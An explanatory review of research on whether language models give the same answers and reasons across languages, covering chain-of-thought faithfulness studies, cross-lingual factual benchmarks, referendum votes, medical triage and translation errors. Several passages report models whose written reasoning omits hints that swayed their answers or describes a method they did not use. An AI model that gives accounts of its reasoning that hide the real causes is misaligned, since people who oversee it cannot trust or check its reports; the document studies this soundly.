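# Whether language models give the same reasons in different languages

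## What it would mean for a model's reasons to agree across languages

A large language model is a program that answers questions by generating text from patterns it has learned in a very large body of writing. The widely used models work in many languages and usually give reasons with their answers. Teachers, auditors and people who monitor AI systems for misbehaviour read those reasons to decide whether they can rely on an answer. If two people ask the same question, one in Hindi and one in English, they read different texts. Researchers have only recently begun to study two questions together: whether the two texts give the same reasons, and whether either text gives the reasons that actually produced the answer.

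*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from biology. A model correctly answered the same ten-option multiple-choice question about seed dormancy in English and in Chinese. In English, it defined dormancy as a suspension of growth that lets a seed survive bad conditions until good ones arrive, then went straight to ruling out the other nine options. In Chinese, it defined dormancy as a state in which a seed may fail to sprout even when water, temperature and oxygen are suitable. It then explained what ends that state (combinations of temperature, light, water, damage to the seed coat and species-specific cues) before turning to the options. A student who read only the English text could conclude that a dormant seed just needs better conditions, and would not learn that better conditions may not be enough.

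### The terms

A stated reason, or rationale, is any text that a model gives to support its answer, whether before or after the answer. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. A model generates each new word from all the words before it, so a trace can influence the answer but an explanation requested afterwards cannot. That explanation may still correctly describe how the model reached the answer.

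Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will trust a false account of the decision, which Jacovi and Goldberg regard as possibly the worst case. They also argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do that would not need one. Researchers therefore have to use indirect tests. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions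 and can give different results.

A model's answer can involve three languages: the input language, in which it receives the question; the reasoning language, in which it writes its trace; and the reporting language, in which it is told to explain its answer. In the seed example the input and reasoning languages changed together, but all three can differ. For instance, a customer writes in Hindi, the model works through the case in English, and the company that runs the service wants a report in German. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) shows why the reporting language should be considered separately. When models explained their decisions about non-English texts in English, the evidence they cited often matched human choices better than the evidence they cited in the language of the text, but it was frequently less faithful.

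Parallel questions are versions of one question in several languages, all meant to have the same meaning. Answer consistency is the degree to which a model gives them the same answer. Trace consistency is the degree to which its traces contain the same steps in the same order. Trace consistency is harder to define precisely, because two traces can differ without giving different reasons. Sun and colleagues also print two solutions to a problem about a compressed gas, one in Hindi and one in Russian. Both calculate the original volume (4.65 + 2.20 = 6.85 cubic decimetres), apply Boyle's law to get a pressure of about 3.42 bar, and convert that to 3.38 atmospheres. Only the Russian solution lists the given data in a separate step, and few readers would say that the model had different reasons in the two languages. The traces in the seed example differ more, and any measure of trace consistency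 needs a threshold somewhere between the two examples.

### Four possible outcomes

Both a model's decisions and its reasons can agree or disagree across languages. In the invented example below, a bank asks a model in English and in Hindi whether to grant the same loan to the same applicant.

| | Same reasons | Different reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Both versions refuse the loan because the applicant's income is too low for the repayments. | Both versions refuse. The English one cites the low income, the Hindi one cites two missed payments last year. |
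| Different decision | Both versions cite a low income and a spotless payment record. The English one refuses the loan and the Hindi one grants it. | The English version refuses because the income is low. The Hindi version grants the loan because the applicant's flat would cover the debt. |

Comparing only the decisions would not distinguish the left column from the right. The difference matters to the bank's customers because an applicant will look for a better-paid job if told the reason was income, but not if told it was missed payments.

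If the two versions in the lower left cell really do cite the same considerations and reach opposite verdicts, those considerations cannot fully explain either verdict. Something that appears in neither text made the difference, perhaps the weight given to each consideration, or perhaps chance. Only this outcome is enough by itself to show that the stated reasons are incomplete, though it does not show whether anything in them is false.

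### The debate over English traces

The suspicion that models' stated reasons might not be their real ones comes from work in English. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues arranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, often picked that position even when the answer there was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their reasoning traces, the models argued in detail for the wrong options and never mentioned the pattern.

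The same year, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the traces to see whether the model's answers depended on them. The effect varied by task. The trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Where the trace makes no difference, the reasoning is probably post hoc, meaning that the model produces it after the conclusion is settled. Lanham and colleagues note that post-hoc reasoning is not necessarily unfaithful. A model could settle on an answer early and then give a correct account of how it got there.

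Much of the later evidence comes from hint tests. The experimenter adds a cue to the question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C, keeps the cases in which the model switches to C, and counts how many reasoning traces mention the cue. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on twelve models with publicly available weights and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so models that reason in writing do not all have low rates. The measured rate also depends on how the traces are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 traces gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

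Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace's failure to mention a hint proves less than people have assumed. A model's computation runs along many paths at once, but a trace is a single line of prose, so any trace must leave things out. On their view, an omission makes a trace incomplete, which is a different fault from being unfaithful. In the first of two supporting experiments, they sampled the same prompt 128 times. When the hint came from a professor, one small model, Gemma-3-4b, had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, far above its rate for a single attempt. Two other small models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or in a visual mark, extra attempts hardly increased these models' chances of mentioning it.

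The 90% figure calls for some caution because the program that decided whether a trace mentioned the hint had a precision of only 36%, and a measure that requires only one hit in sixteen will include false positives.

Their second experiment seems to me the stronger evidence.

One experiment paired the question, without the hint, with a reasoning trace that the model had written when the hint was present. It used only traces that did not mention the hint. These traces still shifted the probability of the hinted answer, so the hint had worked partly through the written reasoning, even though that reasoning did not mention it.

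Barez and colleagues accept part of this. They require that a trace's steps make a difference to the answer, that the answer really depend on them, and that the trace disclose every critical cause, but not that it record every internal computation. They also require logical soundness, though they concede that a model can reason badly and report it faithfully. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the third requirement, disclosure. A hint that flips the answer is a critical cause on any ordinary reading, and a user who wants to predict what the model will do next time needs to know about it. But a trace's failure to mention the hint does not show that the rest of the trace had no effect on the answer.

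By 2026 much of the argument had moved from whether traces are faithful to when they are. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict a model's eventual answer from its internal activity while the model was still writing the trace. On questions that mostly require recall, the classifier could predict the answer long before the text gave any sign of one. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and internal activity moved towards the answer together. GPT-OSS, a second model, showed a similar but weaker contrast between the two kinds of question.

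### Three hypotheses

Three accounts could explain why a model's reasons differ, or fail to differ, between languages.

One possibility is that the computation is shared and only the wording differs. The model turns the English and the Chinese question into much the same internal representation, works out the answer from that, and then words it in the usual style of each language. If this is right, answers to parallel questions should match except for differences caused by translation or chance. Reasons should differ between languages about as much as they differ between two runs in one language. An intervention on the shared representation that changes the answer in English should change it in Chinese too.

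The second hypothesis is that the computation itself depends on the language and the model reports it accurately. If so, the reasons should differ across languages by more than ordinary variation, and those differences should affect the answers. For example, if the Chinese trace relies on a fact that the English one never uses, corrupting that fact should change the Chinese answer but not the English one. A case from Sun and colleagues appears to fit this hypothesis. Asked whether a lifeboat can rescue people in the Hooke Sea, which does not exist, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered yes in Arabic, English and Vietnamese, and no in Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Chinese. The traces for the yes answers treat the place as an ordinary sea, while those for the no answers describe it as fictional or a play on words. Each answer follows from the accompanying interpretation, but a model that had reached the answer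 first could have produced the same traces.

The third hypothesis is that the model composes its reasons to suit an answer it reached another way. If so, the answer should be detectable before the trace is finished, edits to the trace should often leave the answer unchanged, and a change of reporting language could change the reasons without changing the answer. Sun and colleagues give an example in which some of this is visible. Claude Opus 4.6 had to calculate the difference in premium between two life insurance policies, but the question did not supply the rates. The model assumed different rates in English, Spanish and Chinese, and chose a different wrong option in each. In the Chinese trace, it started with one pair of rates, dropped it, and then divided the figure in one of the options by fifteen to find what the rates would have to be.

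Different hypotheses can be true of different questions. The seed question mostly tests recall, and Boppana and colleagues found that answers to such questions were settled early, so the third hypothesis is a serious candidate there. The hypotheses can also hold to different degrees in different languages. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, found that on knowledge questions, models generally depended more on their traces in languages with little training text, such as Yoruba, than in English. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) reports that on math problems, Gemma and Qwen models were more faithful in less well represented languages than in English, while Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse.

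### Why agreement and disagreement are both weak evidence

Using consistency between languages as a test of faithfulness requires a question and its translation to be similar inputs for the model. The test could then rest on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind existing tests, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, different explanations for similar inputs and outputs are a sign of unfaithfulness, so at least one of the two traces for the seed question would be unfaithful. The question and its translation are similar to a bilingual reader, but the first and second hypotheses differ on whether the model processes them in a similar way.

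Different reasons can also both be good, since many correct answers have several valid derivations and a model may follow more than one at the same time. Barez and colleagues describe how a model might find the square root of 144 by recalling that 12 × 12 = 144, running a procedure for square roots, and matching the problem to similar ones, all in parallel. If an English trace reported only the first route and a Hindi trace only the second, both would be accurate but incomplete.

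Agreement isn't reliable evidence of faithfulness either, because a model can repeat a false explanation in every language. When researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the rough size of the sum, with something like a lookup table, alongside others that calculated. Asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Schools teach that method in many languages, so the model might well give the same wrong account in all of them, and a measure of trace consistency would give it a perfect score. Agreement doesn't show that an answer is right, either. Claude Opus 4.6 denied in all seven languages that Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office is a European political agency, though the benchmark's answer is yes. Each time, it took the phrase to mean a body of the European Union or a similar institution.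 That shared reason may still be faithful, since a model that read the phrase this way would answer no.

Chance complicates both readings because models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different traces. Zaman and Srivastava sampled repeatedly and found that a cause that appears in one trace can be missing from the next, even when the model, question and language stay the same. A single English trace and a single Hindi trace might differ for that reason alone. Sun and colleagues compared traces for two English wordings of the same question and found that they agreed more closely than traces in different languages did. This is a step towards separating the effect of language from that of chance, but they did not rerun an identical prompt, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling.

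## Benchmarks that compare answers across languages

The simplest way to look for differences between languages is to compare a model's answers and ignore its reasons. Researchers ask the model the same questions in each language, convert the replies to a common form and count how often they match. Early tests asked about facts, such as where someone was born. Later ones have covered referendums and medical advice, where a different answer could matter a good deal to the person asking.

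### Why accuracy is not enough

A model's accuracy in each language only loosely limits how often its answers agree across languages. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions in English and Hindi, and gets 80 right in English and 60 right in Hindi. It could have answered anywhere from 40 to 60 of the questions correctly in both languages.

Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, credit Jiang and colleagues with a measure of how much a model's correct answers overlap between two languages. It divides the number of questions the model gets right in both languages by the number it gets right in at least one. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right in one language, 60 in the other, and 55 in both, it gets 80 + 60 − 55 = 85 right in at least one, so the overlap is 55/85, or 0.65. With the same two accuracies,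 the overlap could be anywhere from 0.40 (40/100) to 0.75 (60/80).

In practice, overlap can provide very little information beyond accuracy. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is mostly English, throughout its training on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. Each language's overlap with English closely followed accuracy in that language, because the model could almost always recall in English any fact it could recall in another language. In the Hindi example, that would mean 60 right in both languages and 80 in at least one, so the overlap would equal the Hindi accuracy divided by the English accuracy.

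Overlap also leaves out the 15 questions in the example that the model gets wrong in both languages. The overlap would be 0.65 whether the model named the same wrong city in English and Hindi or a different one in each. But only a shared mistake suggests that the two languages draw on the same stored information.

Qi and colleagues designed RankC to count shared mistakes as well. Their questions are sentences with a gap, such as "Steve Jobs worked for ...", each with about ten candidate answers. In each language, the researchers rank the candidates by the probability the model gives them and then compare the two rankings. For a question with N candidates, P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two languages have in common, in any order. The score for the question is a weighted average:

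score = w₁ × P@1 + w₂ × P@2 + … + w_N × P@N

where w_j = e^(N−j) / (e^(N−1) + e^(N−2) + … + e^0)

RankC is the mean of these scores over all questions. Each weight is about 2.7 times the next one, so the top of the ranking counts most.

Qi and colleagues give an example in which a model ranks three candidates for the original language of *The Godfather*. When asked in English, the model ranks them Italian, English, Russian. When asked in Spanish, it ranks them Italian, Russian, English. The first choices match, so P@1 is 1. The top two share only Italian, so P@2 is 1/2, and P@3 is 1 because both lists contain all three candidates. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the score is 0.88. The film is in English, so the model gets a high score despite being wrong in both languages.

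RankC values are easy to misread because the scale does not start at zero. Two unrelated rankings of ten candidates would score about 16% on average. Two languages with the same first choice on every question would score at least 79%. (Qi and colleagues put this second figure at about 63%, which is the weight of first place alone, but a shared first choice also counts in every longer list.)

RankC's formula doesn't use the correct answers, so in that sense it is independent of accuracy, but the two still tend to rise together. As Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, a perfectly accurate model must also be perfectly consistent. They propose a test for whether a change to a model's setup makes it more consistent or only more accurate. The test sorts pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is right.

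Suppose that in the Hindi example the model gives the same wrong answer to 5 of the 15 questions it gets wrong in both languages. It also gets 55 right in both, so its answers agree on 60% of the questions. A new setup then raises the number right in both to 70 and lowers the number wrong in both to 10. If a third of those 10 wrong answers still match, the improved accuracy alone would raise agreement to about 73%. Only agreement above 73% would count as a gain in consistency. Diskind and colleagues found one such gain, of 6 percentage points, when they had models work on each question in several languages.

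### Early tests on facts

Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, tested mBERT and XLM-R, two early multilingual models that fill gaps in sentences, in 46 languages. They compared paraphrases within each language, such as "Albert Einstein was born in ..." and "Albert Einstein is originally from ...", so their figures don't measure agreement between languages. Averaged over the languages, two paraphrases produced the same answer only 43% of the time in each model, which shows that answers were unstable even within a single language.

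Fierro and Søgaard's Japanese results show that a model can answer consistently without knowing the facts. mBERT gave matching answers to 52% of Japanese paraphrase pairs and 53% of English ones. But it was right only 15% of the time in Japanese, against 35% in English, and part of the Japanese agreement came from repeating one common wrong word. When they counted only matching answers that were also correct, the rate fell to 10% in Japanese and 28% in English.

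A year later, Qi and colleagues compared answers across languages, using 6,792 questions in each of 17 languages. Average RankC was about 32% for XLM-R and mT5, and 25% for BLOOM-3b. RankC is at least 79% when the first choices are identical, so BLOOM-3b gave the same first answer in two languages at most about a third of the time.

Qi and colleagues also compared BLOOM models of different sizes. From the smallest, with 560 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), to the largest, with 7.1 billion, accuracy rose from 21.1% to 27.8%, and consistency, measured by RankC, rose from 23.1% to 26.3%. They concluded that larger models know more without becoming more consistent. This slightly overstates the result, since consistency did rise by about three points, though that is a small gain for a nearly thirteenfold increase in size.

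The number of word fragments two languages share predicted how consistently models answered across them. Models split words into fragments before processing them, and languages with the same script and related vocabulary have more of these in common. Even in closely related languages, a model could give different answers when the words in a particular question differed. When asked where David Cameron worked, BLOOM-3b answered London in Russian and Moscow in Ukrainian.

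Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, compared a version of XLM-R with a similar model that has a vocabulary more than three times as large. The larger vocabulary should leave languages with fewer fragments in common, yet it made the model slightly more consistent. Shared fragments may help, but models can evidently connect languages in other ways. Ai and colleagues agreed with Qi and colleagues that increasing model size brought limited gains.

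In a small experiment, Qi and colleagues altered BLOOM-3b's parameters so that, in English, it would complete "Steve Jobs worked for" with Microsoft instead of Apple. They then compared the model's scores for the two companies, scaled to add up to 1. The score for Microsoft rose from 0.05 to 0.81 in English. It also rose to 0.88 in Spanish and 0.76 in Vietnamese, which both have a high RankC with English. It reached only 0.19 in Hungarian and 0.09 in Greek, which have a low RankC with English. Five other edits gave the same pattern.

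The edit affected some languages but had little effect on others, so even a single model may use a shared computation for only some pairs of languages.

Matching answers are harder to count when chatbots write free text, because there is no fixed list of candidates. Xing, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 which team Lionel Messi played for. It named Paris Saint-Germain in English and Spanish, which they counted as correct, and Barcelona, his previous club, in Chinese and Japanese. To compare answers in bulk, they used a program that turns sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, and measured how close the lists were. GPT-3.5 scored 0.706. The correct answers, compared across languages in the same way, scored only 0.849, so even a perfect model would have fallen well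 short of 1.

### Factual recall in more recent models

Newer models get more facts right, but their accuracy still differs between languages. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports that larger models were more accurate on everyday trivia, but several with more than 20 billion parameters still varied noticeably between languages. Diskind and colleagues asked about facts that Wikipedia covers in all 13 languages they tested. When the model answered directly in the language of the question, it was right 66.5% of the time in English, 39.3% in Japanese and 37.3% in Chinese.

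When the model tried each Chinese question 13 times in Chinese, it got 63.6% of the questions right at least once. When it spread the attempts over different languages, that rose to 80.1%. For English questions, the figures were 84.0% and 87.2%. Some of the extra successes may be lucky guesses, since switching languages probably produces a wider range of guesses. Still, the gain on Chinese questions suggests that the model had learned many facts that it had trouble recalling in Chinese. This fits the second hypothesis, that the computation itself depends on the language.

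A single answer per language can hide differences between languages in how consistently the model gives that answer. To measure this, Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, had four models answer each open question ten times at each of two temperatures (the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words). The models included Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick, and the questions were in English, German, Spanish, Bulgarian, Swedish and Korean. Another model, GPT-5.1, converted the replies into standard English answers, and Manev compared how often each answer came up in each language.

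The comparison used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two languages produce the same answers equally often and 1 when they have no answers in common. If p and q are an answer's frequencies in the two languages and m is the average of p and q, the distance is

√(½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m))

with each sum running over all the answers. Suppose a model calls someone an actor in five of ten English replies and seven of ten Swedish ones, and a singer in the rest. The distance is then about 0.17.

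The average for a pair of languages ranged from 0.126 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.282 for Bulgarian and Korean. It varied more by type of fact: 0.125 for capital cities, 0.363 for religion, 0.397 for city of origin and 0.405 for occupation. A country usually has one capital, but a person can have several occupations, and Manev deliberately chose types of fact that may have more than one correct answer. For example, the chess player Boris Spassky was born in Russia and later became a French citizen, so a model that answers Russia in one language and France in another is inconsistent, though neither answer is wrong.

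It is less clear how much of the distance comes from language. Two batches of ten English replies could easily split 5–5 and 7–3 by chance, which alone would give a distance of 0.17, more than the average for capitals. Manev's baseline results do not include a distance between two batches in the same language. Manev argues that the differences are systematic because they appeared at both temperatures, but small batches are noisy at either temperature. Batches are also noisier for occupations, where replies vary more, so even the contrast with capitals may be partly due to chance.

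### How models voted in Swiss referendums

Political questions have no answer key, so consistency has to be measured without accuracy. Switzerland is convenient for testing this because the government publishes official information on each referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave these texts to leading models from nine companies and asked them to vote on 48 federal proposals from 2021 to 2026. The main comparison used only the short official summary of each proposal. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of the German questions in this form, which left eight models. Barmettler set the temperature to 0 to minimize random variation.

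| Model | Same answer in all four languages | Yes votes: German | French | Italian | Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
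| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in every language on 47 of the 48 proposals, while Mistral did so on 24. Much of Llama's inconsistency came from Italian, in which it approved almost every proposal.

Qwen and Grok have the same score, but Grok's is less impressive because it voted no on nearly every proposal. If its answers in the four languages were independent and it voted no just as often, all four would still match on about 61% of proposals. For Qwen, which voted yes about half the time, the figure would be 12%.

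Mistral's 82% yes rate in Romansh should also be read with caution, because Mistral refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions and Barmettler left refusals out of the calculation. The 82% is therefore based on about 28 answers, roughly 23 of them yes. If the refusals counted as no votes, the figure would drop to about 48%. That is still far above Mistral's 17% in German, but the difference between the languages would be less than half as large.

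Refusals also tend to raise the consistency score. When Mistral refused a question in Romansh, Barmettler compared only the answers in the remaining languages, and three answers are more likely to match than four. Mistral's 50.0% is therefore probably too high. The German title and date of each referendum also stayed in the prompt in every language, which may have made every model's answers more similar across languages.

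German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland have long voted differently on subjects such as European integration and welfare. If the models were imitating each region's voters, their German and French answers should differ on the proposals that divided the two regions. Barmettler tested this and found no significant relationship, but with 48 proposals, the test had only about a 55% chance of detecting a modest one.

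### Medical advice

Like moral verdicts, medical judgments can shift with language, and such a shift can determine whether someone gets treatment in time. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B in English and Chinese. When asked to spot conversations that stigmatise mental illness, GPT-4o caught 46.6% in English and 42.8% in Chinese. The share of its flags that were correct did not change significantly. Qwen3 also missed more in Chinese. When the models rated the severity of depression from social media posts, both underestimated it more often in Chinese.

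These gaps are small, and the first barely shows in GPT-4o's overall accuracy, which was 73.7% in English and 71.7% in Chinese. They deserve attention because the models' errors in Chinese leaned towards underestimating illness, whereas a few more random mistakes would have included both overestimates and underestimates.

Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, found a larger shift with a single case. The patient is 38 and has had a two-week headache that painkillers do not relieve, with blurred vision and morning nausea. Wong described this case to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each, and asked for a severity score and a recommendation. The average severity was almost the same in every language, between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10. But the model recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in both English and Arabic, 20% in Chinese, 13% in Spanish,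 and none in Hindi or Japanese.

A benchmark that recorded only the most common answer in each language would have missed this. In all six languages, most runs did not recommend the emergency room, so the model would have scored 100% for consistency.

Wong's explanation is that the model guesses the patient's country from the language and then follows that country's medical customs. Some of the evidence for this is strong. Telling the model in English that the patient was in Tokyo cut emergency recommendations from 30% to 6.7%, and telling it the patient was in Mumbai cut them to zero. Translating the Japanese description into English raised emergency recommendations from zero to 36.7%, so the Japanese text still contained the symptoms.

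The rates still differed widely when Wong added a sentence to every version placing the patient in the United States. They ranged from 40% in English and 46.7% in Japanese to 90% in Arabic and 96.7% in Chinese, so language evidently had an effect that the stated country did not explain. Wong tested only one model and one set of symptoms, so it is unclear whether the result holds for others.

It is also unclear which answer was right, since Wong did not ask doctors in each country what they would recommend, and Japanese patients normally go to a clinic first. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, note that most multilingual medical benchmarks translate the questions and correct answers from one language and count any other answer as an error. But official guidance can differ even for a common disease. American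 osteoporosis guidelines use a fracture-risk tool with about 10 variables, while those in German-speaking countries use one with more than 50.

A model's explanation of how a drug works should not depend on the language of the question, but the screening schedule it recommends may depend on the country. Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates these two kinds of question. Without one, a consistency score for medical advice will mix real failures with reasonable adjustments. The language of a question also doesn't reliably indicate which country's advice applies, since a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, rural Mexico or Buenos Aires.

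### When the answers match but the reasons are unknown

A model can give the same wrong answer in every language, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on a yes-or-no question about the Foreign and Commonwealth Office. Any two wrong answers to such a question must match, because only one wrong answer is possible.

Even correct and consistent answers are little evidence of how the model reached them. Barmettler told the models to reply with only yes or no, so they gave no reasons to compare. GPT-5.4's votes in German matched the actual referendum results 97.9% of the time. It may have weighed each proposal the same way in every language, or it may have learned the results from news reports, in which case it could give the same answer in all four languages without weighing anything.

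Barmettler checked for memorization by comparing referendums held before and after each model's release, and found no significant drop in agreement with the voters on the later ones. But few models could be tested on many later referendums. Command A and Llama, the two models for which Barmettler gives figures, had eight each, and neither was among the most consistent.

Different answers do not reveal the reasons either, and in Wong's experiment the explanations did not help. The model had to write its explanation in English whatever the input language. The explanations described the same possible danger, raised pressure inside the skull, and the same need for a brain scan. None mentioned where the patient might be. This result fits the lower left cell of the earlier table, with the same reasons and different decisions. Someone who read only the explanations would have had little basis for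 guessing which patients the model had sent to the emergency room.

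## How much of the difference comes from translation and chance

If a model refuses a loan in English and grants it in Hindi, language is only one possible cause. The Hindi text may not mean quite the same as the English, or the model may have answered differently by chance, as it might if asked twice in English. Most multilingual benchmarks are translations of English tests, so researchers need to check both explanations before attributing the difference to the language itself.

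### How a translated question becomes a different question

Some translations are wrong. MGSM consists of 250 grade-school maths problems that professional translators put into ten languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found that the German version of a problem about how many girls are not in the girl scouts left out the "not". In another problem, an orange that costs 5 less than a watermelon was translated as costing 5 times less. A model that correctly solved the German scouts problem as written would get a different answer from the English one and be marked wrong. Its reasoning would also differ between the two languages, but could still be faithful.

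Machine translation can introduce strange errors. In *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks*, Plaza, Melero and colleagues (2024) translated parts of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, into Spanish. Azure Translator rendered the painter John Constable's name as "Juan Alguacil", and GPT-4 picked Constable in English but Joshua Reynolds in Spanish.

A translation can also be right word for word but lose an idiom's meaning. Another MMLU question is about the "American multiplication table", an old phrase for the rapid growth of the US population. Spanish has no such expression, so the literal translation sounds like arithmetic. GPT-4 got the question right in English and wrong in Spanish.

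Sometimes a test's sentences are translated correctly but its answers no longer fit. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. *KorNLI and KorSTS* (2020) describes an English pair in which the first sentence contains "sir" and the second calls the same person "the man". The usual Korean word for "sir" also applies to women, so in Korean the second sentence no longer follows from the first. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) give a French example in which the answer "Wrong", meant as a moral judgment, became "Faux", which means factually false.

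Translation can also make a question easier. Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026), in *Recovered in Translation*, point out that adjectives in many languages have masculine and feminine endings. If a model has to choose which of two nouns fits a sentence, and only one matches the adjective's gender, the ending reveals the answer.

Finally, translated text often reads unnaturally even when the meaning is right. MMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, is reputed to be a human translation, but Hindi speakers who worked on *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) thought its Hindi read like archaic machine translation. In a blind comparison of three versions of 50 questions, they gave 45% of their votes to a new translation by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 38% to an edited version of MMMLU's translation, and at most 17% to the unedited one. A model that does badly on such text might do better on the Hindi people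 actually write.

### What happens to scores when the errors are fixed

On the original MGSM, GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English and 80.0% in French. Peter and colleagues first changed the program that reads the final number from each reply. The old version was written for English punctuation, so it read the French "2.000" as 2. The new program raised the French score to 90.0%, and correcting the questions as well raised it to 98.4%, compared with 99.6% in English. The gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2. For Gemma 3 27B in Bengali, the new program alone raised the score from 45.2% to 86.4%, mostly because it could read Bengali numerals.

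The corrected gap between languages is probably smaller than the real one. Peter and colleagues looked for errors in the questions that most strong models had failed, then retranslated or reworded each one until models could solve it. This repairs bad translations, but it can also remove questions that were hard because of the language. They also clarified 22 of the English questions. Some smaller models still had a sizeable gap after the corrections. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored 97.2% in English and 85.2% in Swahili.

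Thellmann and colleagues estimated how much translation errors lower accuracy without choosing questions in this way. They took machine translations of MMLU and two other benchmarks into European languages, had GPT-5.2 mark the errors, and compared the marks with eight models' answers. GPT-5.2 found at least one error in 63% of the translations. Models were 6.8 points less likely to answer correctly when the translation had an error, after controlling for whether they had solved the English version. These figures suggest that translation errors lowered the models' accuracy by about 4 points overall. This estimate is rough because GPT-5.2's marks matched those of professional translators only moderately well, and questions that are hard to translate may be hard to answer for other reasons.

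Translation may explain about half of the individual disagreements in the Spanish study. GPT-4 answered 69 questions correctly in English but wrongly in Azure's Spanish translation. Two experts found translation problems in 59 of them, and after corrections GPT-4 got 34 of the 69 right. However, GPT-4 might have answered some of those 34 correctly on a second attempt anyway, and Plaza and colleagues did not rerun the uncorrected questions to check.

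### Urgency ratings for crisis messages

In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) used ChatGPT to write disaster scenarios, selected 100, and translated them into 29 languages with a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model. Eight graduate students, two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi, sorted the scenarios into six levels of urgency. Each student rated half in English and the other half in their native language. A small, one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 rated all 100 scenarios in every language, with the instructions translated too.

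These are the four scenarios on which the model's ratings varied most:

| Scenario | English | Spanish | Indonesian | Marathi | Chinese | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major gas leak in a residential area | Critical | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not urgent |
| Tornado in the city centre | Critical | Low | Medium | Critical | Medium | Not urgent |
| Rivers rising rapidly | Medium | High | Low | Critical | High | Not urgent |
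| Strong winds, minor damage possible | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not urgent | No valid rating |

Ticona and Anastasopoulos conclude that the students, unlike the model, were consistent across languages. The students did use the six levels about equally often in each language, but their ratings of individual scenarios look much less consistent. None of the scenarios they rated critical in English kept that rating in translation, and 28.6% fell all the way to not urgent. At every level, fewer than 30% of scenarios kept the same rating.

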